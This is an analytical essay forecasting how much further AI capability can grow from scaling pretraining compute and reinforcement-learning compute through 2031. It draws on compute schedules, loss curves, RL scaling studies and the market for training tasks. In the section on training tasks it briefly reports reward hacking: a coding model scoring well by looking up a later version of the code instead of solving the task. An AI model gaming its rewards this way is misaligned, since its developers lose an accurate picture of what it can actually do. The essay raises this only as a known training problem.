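A forecaster can include these doubts by counting Mythos Preview as a fraction of an event. The record of broad indices to the end of 2026 is about five years long. If it contains no other six-month jumps from scaling, the Jeffreys prior gives an expected number of such jumps over the next three years of 0.5/5 × 3, or 0.3, without Mythos Preview and 1.5/5 × 3, or 0.9, with it. A forecaster who gives Mythos Preview a one-in-four chance of having been such a jump counts it as a quarter of an event and gets 0.75/5 × 3, or 0.45.

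## How much more can scaling pretraining add?

Vladimir Nesov's estimates of training compute leave room by 2031 for about three more steps as large as the one from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos 5. These steps need not be capability jumps, because each is worth less than a year of ordinary progress and developers need months to make it. The count is also uncertain, because Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind its models.

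### Counting the remaining steps

Nesov judges how much future scaling can add by the effects of past differences in compute. He guesses that Anthropic pretrained Opus 4.5 and its close successors with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and Mythos 5 with about 1.3 × 10^27. A company might be able to do a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2031.

Nesov then adjusts for sparsity. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. With "8x sparsity", it has eight times as many parameters in total as it uses at once. Training compute depends mainly on the parameters in use, so the rest add ability for little extra compute. He estimates that each doubling of sparsity helps about as much as training with 1.4 times the compute.

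| | Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 to a 2031 model |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 4.3 times | 154 times |
| Sparsity | 4x to 8x, worth 1.4 times | 8x to 30x, worth 1.9 times |
| Effective compute | about 6 times | about 300 times |

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, every sixfold increase adds the same amount, so the number of steps is a ratio of logarithms:

steps left = ln(300) / ln(6) ≈ 3.2

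Nesov writes 3.3, which is close enough given how rough the inputs are.

Nesov estimates training operations by guessing how much electric power a company can devote to one run, converting that into a number of chips, and assuming that the chips run for three months at 40% of their theoretical speed. For the largest models of 2026 he assumes 300 megawatts, enough for 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Under these assumptions, a run uses about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The figure for Mythos 5 is therefore an estimate of how many operations Anthropic could have used, and the actual number may differ.

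### How do these steps compare with the trend?

Ho and colleagues also projected future progress in steps, but their steps are larger. They extended the frontier trend of 0.55 units a year by three years, to October 2028, for a gain of 1.65 units. That equals three steps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or about two the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Across the trend's 95% interval, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, the gain would be 2.4 to 3.6 of the smaller steps.

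Their projection covers gains from every source, while Nesov's count covers only larger pretraining runs and sparser models. We can put both on one scale with Ho and colleagues' estimate that capability rises by 0.168 units each time the logarithm of compute rises by one:

| Gain | Capability units | GPT-4.5-to-GPT-5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One Opus-to-Mythos step (6 times) | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| All the remaining room to 2031 (300 times) | 0.96 | 1.7 |
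| The overall trend continued for five years | 2.75 | 4.9 |

By this rough conversion, scaling pretraining would provide about a third of the progress needed to stay on trend until 2031. That is consistent with *My picture of the present in AI*, which attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to better algorithms and the rest to training compute and data.

Scaling pretraining would also contribute less over time. Growth in compute has been adding about 0.25 units a year, according to Ho and colleagues' figures. Nesov expects raw pretraining compute to grow only 11-fold between 2028 and 2031, which would add about 0.13 units a year. If nothing else changed, overall progress would slow from 0.55 to 0.43 units a year.

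### When is a step also a jump?

A step becomes a jump only if it arrives well before the trend would have delivered the same gain. Its value in time depends on how quickly effective compute normally grows:

months of progress = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold gain equals 0.78 years of growth, or 9.3 months. If the last model was exactly on trend and the new one arrives six months later, the trend already accounts for six of those 9.3 months, so the new model is about three months ahead of trend. With a threshold of six months, it doesn't count as a jump.

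| Yearly growth in effective compute | Value of a sixfold gain | Lead if it arrives after 6 months | Lead if it arrives after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 15.5 months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 10 times | 9.3 months | 3.3 months | −2.7 months |
| 26 times | 6.6 months | 0.6 months | −5.4 months |

The bottom row uses the growth rate implied by Ho and colleagues' central estimates. This row may be too strict, because that rate includes better algorithms, while Nesov's sixfold gain mostly excludes them. If algorithms also improved at their usual rate of sixfold a year during the six months, the new model would have about 15 times the effective compute of the last one and a lead of about four months.

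The top row shows that if progress slows for long enough that forecasters fit a flatter trend line, an ordinary sixfold step can put a model more than nine months ahead of that line. Because jumps are measured against the trend, a slowdown in pretraining after 2028 could make them easier to record, even as it made large steps rarer.

If pretraining grows tenfold a year, getting six months ahead of the trend takes a tenfold gain within six months of an on-trend model. The 300-fold room for growth contains fewer than two and a half such gains, so pretraining alone could produce at most two six-month jumps by 2031, even if developers used all of that room in sudden bursts. It would probably produce fewer, because developers are unlikely to go five years without smaller increases in between.

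### Why does compute arrive in lumps?

Growth in pretraining compute is much less even than a yearly average suggests. Nesov's own schedule shows this:

| Models of | Power for the largest run | Operations | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 MW | 2.1 × 10^25 | |
| 2024 | 50 MW | 2 × 10^26 | 9.5 times |
| 2025 | 150 MW | 6 × 10^26 | 3 times |
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.2 times |
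| 2027 | 1,000 MW | 6 × 10^27 | 4.6 times |
| 2028 | 3,000 MW | 2 × 10^28 | 3.3 times |
| 2029 | 5,000 MW | 8 × 10^28 | 4 times |
| 2030 | 7,000 MW | 1 × 10^29 | 1.25 times |
| 2031 | 11,000 MW | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.2 times |

A company's computing capacity can jump suddenly, partly because data centres open all at once. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since the Colossus 1 data centre launched in August 2024. At that rate, the record grows sixfold in about 18 months, but an individual company gets its increase when its new site starts running.

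New chips add to the unevenness. In the table, the power for the largest run rises only two and a half times between 2023 and 2024, while operations rise more than ninefold. H100s were faster than the chips that trained GPT-4, and Nesov assumes that developers also switched to less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second. He expects that in 2030 companies will keep their newest systems for running existing models and pretrain mostly on older ones, so compute for the largest run will barely grow until the new systems become plentiful.

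A developer also has to be able to serve a model cheaply and quickly. The chips that run it must hold it in memory and read its parameters for every piece of text it writes. Nesov calculates that the compute available for 2024 models was best used on a model with about 4.2 trillion parameters, but that servers at the time could run only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion at a good speed. A new kind of server rack raised the limit to about 27 trillion a year later. Developers who had been training models smaller than their compute allowed could then catch up in one release.

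Research can also make gains arrive in large steps. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-5.5 capped a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The article suggests GPT-5.5 could become the foundation for a generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o was for o1 and o3. A developer that replaces its base model every year or two concentrates its pretraining gains in a few releases, although further training of the same base model adds some gains in between.

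Even with these lumps, a model gets six months ahead of trend only if a step in compute is unusually large or early. When compute rises in equal steps at equal intervals, the best model falls below the long-run trend line between steps and rises above it at each new step. If the line runs through the middle of the steps, the model is never more than half a step ahead. With compute growing tenfold a year, half of a sixfold step is less than five months of growth.

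### GPT-4.5: a large step without a jump

GPT-4.5 was a large pretraining step that produced no jump. OpenAI released it in February 2025, nine months after GPT-4o. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. This gain of 0.32 units is almost the same as the 0.30 that the conversion above gives for one Opus-to-Mythos step.

At the trend rate, scores rise 0.41 units in nine months, so GPT-4.5 was about two months behind where the trend from GPT-4o would have put it. It was also well behind o1, which had come out two months earlier and scores 2.28. OpenAI's extra pretraining produced a real improvement, but a smaller one than reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had produced in less time.

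Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives good reasons to doubt that scaling pretraining was finished, though many people took this as a sign that it was. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier main GPT models were each trained on about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and keeping to that schedule would have required a run of 10^27 operations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Companies had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into ability, but neither this nor the chip shortage is a permanent obstacle to larger pretraining runs.

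The same article shows why the old schedule was hard to sustain. Training a model on a hundred times as much compute every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold a year. You thought a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but even that requires almost fivefold growth a year, which is faster than Nesov expects for the rest of the decade.

### Did Anthropic really use that much compute?

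The figures for Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5 are the weakest inputs to the step count. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses since 2023. Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in many cases the true figure was far lower than 10^26.

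Anthropic hasn't said whether Mythos 5 is one of these models. "Most" allows for exceptions, and the largest and most expensive models are the most likely exceptions. Opus 4.5 isn't covered because it came out in November 2025. But Nesov's figure also applies to the later Opus 4 models, which came out in 2026, and three times the threshold now looks high for at least some of them.

The effect on the step count depends on which figure is wrong:

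| Assumption | Opus 4.5 | Mythos 5 | Size of one step | Room to 2031 | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's estimates | 3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6 times | 300 times | 3.2 |
| Only Opus is too high | 1 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 18 times | 300 times | 2.0 |
| Both are ten times too high | 3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6 times | 3,000 times | 4.5 |

If Mythos 5 used no more compute than the Opus models, the difference between them came from better algorithms and data, so we can't use this method to estimate what more compute can do.

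Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has produced most of the recent gains in capability. As AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run. Compute would still matter a great deal, since companies also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. But if they prefer to use it for those purposes, most of the room for larger pretraining runs could go unused.

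This may not be true of every company. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their figures. A forecast for the field shouldn't cut every developer's estimated compute by the same factor.

### What do OpenAI's loss figures add?

Loss measures the result of pretraining directly, so outsiders don't have to guess at compute. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives each base model's log-perplexity, or average loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, a value of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and a value of 0.76 means about 47%.

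The table combines these losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index (AECI), as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

Apart from GPT-4.5, the losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and training after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

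More compute can't explain much of this fall. By Nesov's estimates, GPT-4.5 had about ten times the useful pretraining compute of GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. The loss then fell by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about four times as much. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount, that drop would have needed roughly ten thousand times GPT-4.5's compute. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have only about twice as much as GPT-4.5.

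Better methods and data must therefore have produced most of the gain, unless the measurement is misleading. OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Only part of this gain should count in a forecast of gains from scaling.

The measurement may be misleading too. Because the sample is OpenAI's own code, a developer that trained on more or better code could lower this loss without improving as much elsewhere. According to thezvi, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that the sample is small. GPT-4o also splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for this, which would make scores before and after the change hard to compare.

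A fall in loss is not by itself a jump in capability. By November 2026, nine months after the bend, the steeper fitted line was 0.10 below the old one, which equals about four and a half years of progress at 0.022 a year. However, METR found no comparable acceleration on the ECI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers have since suggested that models may differ in how well they use extra output, but this is only a hypothesis.

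Capability can stay close to trend even when pretraining clearly improves. Anthropic's best internal model had a loss of 0.231 in September 2026 and 0.225 in November. (Anthropic's losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's.) The best model's AECI score rose from 181.8 to 186.3, a gain of 4.5 points in two months. At the faster trend METR estimates for Anthropic, 1.9 times the old rate, the expected gain was 4.3 points.

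Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach that range in February or March 2027. He thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. That possibility is probably the best argument for a large pretraining jump in the next few years, but the jump would come from new methods rather than scaling.

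The loss curve can't show how much room for improvement is left. Part of any text sample is unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero, and OpenAI doesn't know the lowest value it can reach. Near that minimum, the loss will fall more slowly even if each small improvement means a larger gain in ability.

### Chips, money and data

The three steps also depend on the supply of chips. In Nesov's schedule, the largest run grows about 15-fold between 2026 and 2028. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 11-fold in two years. The gap is less than a fifth of a step, and a company could close it by training across several sites.

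After that the supply gets tighter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They have grown faster than the world's total supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects this to continue in 2026, but warns that the top companies' growth could slow within a few years, once they hold much more of the total. Going from a quarter of the world's compute to all of it would be a one-time fourfold gain, which is less than one sixfold step.

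Money also limits scaling. Nesov's 2031 run uses 11 gigawatts, at a company with about 40 gigawatts in total. He puts the leading companies at 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026, when capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion. If investment stalled and the largest run stayed at its 2028 size, effective compute could still grow by a factor of about 20, or 1.7 steps. Nearly half of the 3.2 steps therefore depend on investors continuing to fund expansion after 2028.

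Data is even scarcer on this schedule. Nesov assumes that developers have up to 200 trillion tokens of unique training data, a token being a short piece of text or other data. The ideal 2031 run would use about 3,000 trillion, or 15 times as many. He splits the shortfall evenly, so the developer repeats the data about four times and makes the model about four times larger than it would otherwise be. This wastes some compute, especially with sparse models, which need more data to reach their potential. If the move from 8x to 30x sparsity added nothing, the room for scaling would shrink from 300 times to 154 times. That still leaves 2.8 steps, so the number of steps depends less on sparsity than on Anthropic's true compute figures.

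Better data can partly make up for having less of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer recipes. A developer running out of text may therefore gain a lot by selecting and cleaning the text it already has.

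But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, about 100 million times fewer than Nesov's estimate for Mythos 5. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithmic improvements help only a little in small runs but much more in large ones, so a small experiment can miss most of their value. Because a larger run can make an existing method more valuable, it is also harder to separate gains from scaling from gains from better algorithms.

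Developers may also choose to delay pretraining. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. In the earlier example of a sixfold gain, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, a six-week delay would cut the new model's lead from 3.3 months to about two.

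## How much more can scaling reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards add?

The best-known public estimate is that a thousandfold increase in RLVR compute would add about half as much capability as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better methods might double that gain. Developers can't repeat the huge increase in RLVR compute that helped drive progress in 2024 and 2025, which was possible only because RLVR initially used almost no compute compared with pretraining.

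### How does RL compute compare with thinking time?

The estimate comes from Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), which starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, over a hundredfold range of compute. One varies the compute for RL training, and the other varies run-time compute, which depends mainly on how long the model reasons before it answers. Ord then checks the pattern in these charts against later OpenAI charts.

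| Models | What increased | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Run-time compute, 100 times | AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% |
| o1 | RL compute, 100 times | AIME score rose from about 33% to 66% |
| o1 and o3 | RL compute, 10,000 times | Score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% |
| o1 to o3 | RL compute, about 10 times | o3 matched o1 with a third of the tokens |
| o3 to GPT-5 | RL compute, by an unknown amount | GPT-5 matched o3 with a third of the tokens |

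A hundredfold increase in run-time compute added 60 percentage points, and a hundredfold increase in RL compute added 33. RL therefore takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute to produce the same gain, so matching a 100-fold increase in run-time compute takes about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

To compare this with pretraining, Ord used the older GPT generations, which were about a hundredfold apart in compute. Two earlier studies had estimated that it takes roughly 1,000 times the run-time compute to match a hundredfold increase in training. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases again, matching one GPT generation takes 1,000², or about a million, times the RL compute. For smaller increases:

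GPT generations gained = log10(increase in RL compute) / 6

A thousandfold increase gives 3/6, or half a generation.

Ho and colleagues' estimates allow a rough conversion from compute to months of progress. A generation, or a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, adds 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77 units. At the trend of 0.55 units a year, that is about 17 months of progress, so half a generation equals about eight months. To get six months ahead of trend through RL compute alone, a developer would need well over 100 times the RL compute that the trend assumes, compared with about five times as much effective compute in pretraining.

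Ord links these poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt. Pretraining gives it feedback on every token, but in RLVR it may write tens of thousands of tokens for a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that RLVR provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. That explains why RL needs so much compute, but a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic chart. For the slope to be shallower, the disadvantage has to grow during training. This may happen because harder tasks need longer attempts, and each attempt still ends in one pass or fail.

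### How reliable is the millionfold figure?

There is little data behind it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that the slopes come from a few points on charts and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. All the RL curves also come from one company and one competition. The GPT-5 comparison adds little, because Ord didn't know how much RL compute the model used and could only say that the gain would fit a tenfold increase.

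A bigger problem is that RL and thinking time aren't fully interchangeable. More thinking time helps only until the model's score levels off, and RL can raise the level at which that happens. Epoch AI notes that RL has let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of run-time compute. RL's gains on those tasks can't be converted into an equivalent amount of thinking time.

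Ord and Epoch AI agree that RL has helped largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning. Anthropic's first reasoning model used about 30 times as many reasoning tokens as the model it probably came from, and most of its gain came from the extra length. Users pay for that length every time they run the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and by December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of that score fell about threefold in eight months. A gain that is too expensive for most users at release may therefore be affordable a year or two later.

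Better methods and tasks can also change the slope. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which one RL recipe improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a common older one, though the experiment was run at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If frontier developers have doubled their slope too, scaling RL compute now improves performance as much as scaling run-time compute by the same factor, and a gain equivalent to one GPT generation takes 1,000 times the RL compute instead of a million.

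| Increase in RL compute | Months of ordinary progress, Ord's slope | Months, slope twice as steep |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 100 times | 5.6 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 8.4 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 times | 17 | 34 |

On Nesov's schedule, the largest pretraining run grows about 150-fold between 2026 and 2031. If RL compute grows by the same factor, it will add about 6 months of ordinary progress on Ord's slope and about 12 on the steeper one. That gain would be spread over five years. Even if it all arrived in one release, it would only just pass a six-month threshold on Ord's slope.

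The slope may also depend on the base model. OpenAI's curves can't show this because o1 and o3 both started from GPT-4o. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with chess. They pretrained small models on human games, trained them with RL on puzzles with one correct line of play, and compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Models with more pretraining started RL with higher scores and improved faster. A billion-parameter model pretrained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) also reports that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL in a commercial coding model.

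If this holds at the frontier, the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss should make its RL compute more valuable, and Ord's fixed slope is too pessimistic. Gains would also be easier to double count, because a single gain can come from both kinds of scaling.

### Can developers predict the gains?

The steeper recipe that Epoch AI cites is called ScaleRL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed it in the first large public study of how RL gains grow with compute. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. They fitted this curve to a model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that succeed:

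R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. B and C_mid therefore describe efficiency, meaning how much compute a model needs to get close to its ceiling.

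The example below uses invented numbers, with a starting pass rate of 20% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, B = 1 | Ceiling 60%, B = 2 | Ceiling 70%, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 20% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 60% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 60% | 70% |

With a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, the first two tenfold increases in compute each add 16 points, and the third adds fewer than 4. Someone who stopped at 100,000 GPU-hours would see an almost straight line and might expect another 16 points from the next tenfold increase.

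In their main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the later results. They also found that several popular adjustments changed the efficiency of training but barely moved the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and longer answers, larger batches of problems and larger models also raised it. One larger model outperformed the small one using a sixth as much RL compute. The ceiling therefore depends on the model and the recipe, and a developer who reaches it can often raise it by changing them.

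The prediction covered only a doubling of compute, a mild test compared with the hundredfold increases in Ord's argument. The run was also small by frontier standards. The 200,000 chips that xAI used to train Grok 4 could complete its 100,000 GPU-hours in 30 minutes.

Even when reward is predictable, the gains may also be narrow. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested on 1,000 held out from the same set. Their curve therefore predicts how well the model will do on more problems of the same kind, and a model could match it exactly without getting better at anything else. Scores also rose on a separate mathematics competition, and the curves held when a model was trained on mathematics and code together, but the researchers left open how far the gains generalise.

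Developers' reports also describe smooth gains. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) both report log-linear improvement, meaning each tenfold increase in RL adds about the same number of points. Microsoft's gains followed this pattern over thousands of training steps. The pattern can't continue forever on any one test, because scores can't exceed 100%, and Microsoft's model had already reached 97% on the 2025 AIME.

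Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted straight lines and saturating curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two shapes were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. A short run therefore can't show where the ceiling is, which is why Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines to their own runs.

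Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind made accurate predictions up to a hundredfold increase in compute in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), but they studied agents that play video games rather than language models. They had to replace the average game score with a rating like the one used in chess, because the average did not rise smoothly. In one game, the best model size also did not grow steadily with compute, so they argue that some RL environments may have no scaling law.

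If developers can forecast most of a run's gain from its first half, making the run longer is unlikely to surprise them. A new training recipe or better tasks are more likely to surprise them, because either can put a model on a different scaling curve.

### Why could RL compute catch up only once?

RLVR began as a tiny part of training, so its early gains took little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

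Some developers have since gone further. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, scaled up RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining itself. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for its later Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL. It built Composer 2.5 on an open model, so it had less reason than a frontier developer to spend on pretraining.

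Scaling up RL gets much more expensive as its share grows. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute and a developer multiplies it by s, total training compute rises by this factor:

(1 + r × s) / (1 + r)

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises total training compute by only 9%. When RL and pretraining use equal compute, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had scaled up RL about a millionfold while no more than doubling the cost of training. For xAI, another millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip in Grok 4's data centre with five data centres of the same size. Ord expected "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL, after which RL could no longer be scaled cheaply. By his formula, a 10-fold increase is worth a sixth of a GPT generation and a 100-fold increase is worth a third,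 so these are fairly small capability steps.

Once RL takes up a large part of training compute, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total. The next table assumes total training compute grows fourfold a year and uses invented figures for RL's share.

| Year | RL share of training | Growth in RL compute | Months of ordinary progress, Ord's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | | |
| 1 | 10% | 40 times | 4.5 |
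| 2 | 50% | 20 times | 3.7 |
| 3 | 60% | 4.8 times | 1.9 |
| 4 | 60% | 4 times | 1.7 |

RL's yearly contribution falls by more than half, even though the developer spends more on it every year. RL's share of the budget could still rise further. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best RL share for the smallest model they compared rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. But raising the share from 50% to 90% would less than double it.

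Nesov applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons in 2025. He thought horizons had plausibly been growing faster because RLVR was catching up with pretraining. He estimated that if this acceleration soon stopped, it would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year in total. This would be a one-time level shift. Ord's figures imply a somewhat larger shift, since a millionfold increase equals one GPT generation, or about 17 months.

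Progress hasn't slowed again, at least at Anthropic, where METR credited most of the current speed-up to AI help with research. It should have slowed by now if the catch-up had been the only cause of faster progress, so another cause may have taken over just as the catch-up ended. Outsiders can't easily check this because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for RL.

### Are there enough tasks to train on?

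More RL compute is of little use without good tasks. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use RL environments. They collected these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Accurate replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
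| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas to train ChatGPT Agent, and developers can reuse such replicas for later models.

The compute for training on a task may cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task in each training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits when developers pay more for them, and a developer probably pays less than $15 per million tokens on its own chips. Still, the estimate shows how a cheap but faulty task can waste more money on compute than the developer saved by buying it.

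Money for tasks doesn't seem to be the main constraint yet. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion buys 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Training on them, at $2,400 of compute per task, would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion.

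But if compute grew a thousandfold and the number of tasks had to grow as fast, a $1 billion budget for tasks would become $1 trillion. Developers can avoid some of that cost by repeating tasks more often during training, as Khatri and colleagues did, or by using longer tasks. They can also automate part of the work. Cursor, for example, uses earlier versions of its model to set up environments and check that they run.

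It is harder to buy good training tasks than to buy many of them. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model might find a bug fix by looking up a later version of the same code. Several interviewees said the hardest part of producing more tasks was managing the people who write them and checking their work. One researcher complained that many website replicas are too buggy to be useful.

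Tasks also become less useful as a model improves, because it learns no more from a task it always passes than from one it always fails. Interviewees wanted an initial pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one said a developer might drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%. Microsoft AI trains only on problems that its model solves in 10% to 80% of attempts. Developers therefore have to keep finding harder tasks just to continue training. Suppliers have responded to this demand. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that the data company Scale AI now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

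### Do the gains spread to tasks that are hard to check?

RL on one subject has mixed effects on others. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, an Alibaba Qwen model and a Google Gemma model, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. When they added 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training, it got better at coding but still didn't improve on every other task.

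They attribute this to RL changing which strategies a model prefers. They compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. A new question gets easier if it suits the strategies that RL has strengthened, and harder if it needs one that RL has made rare.

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, it raised the share of problems that a Qwen model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. But the most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the model succeeded more often on the first try but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts. Shen and colleagues found similarly mixed results in chess. On hard puzzles, RL brought out correct moves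 that the model had almost never played before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

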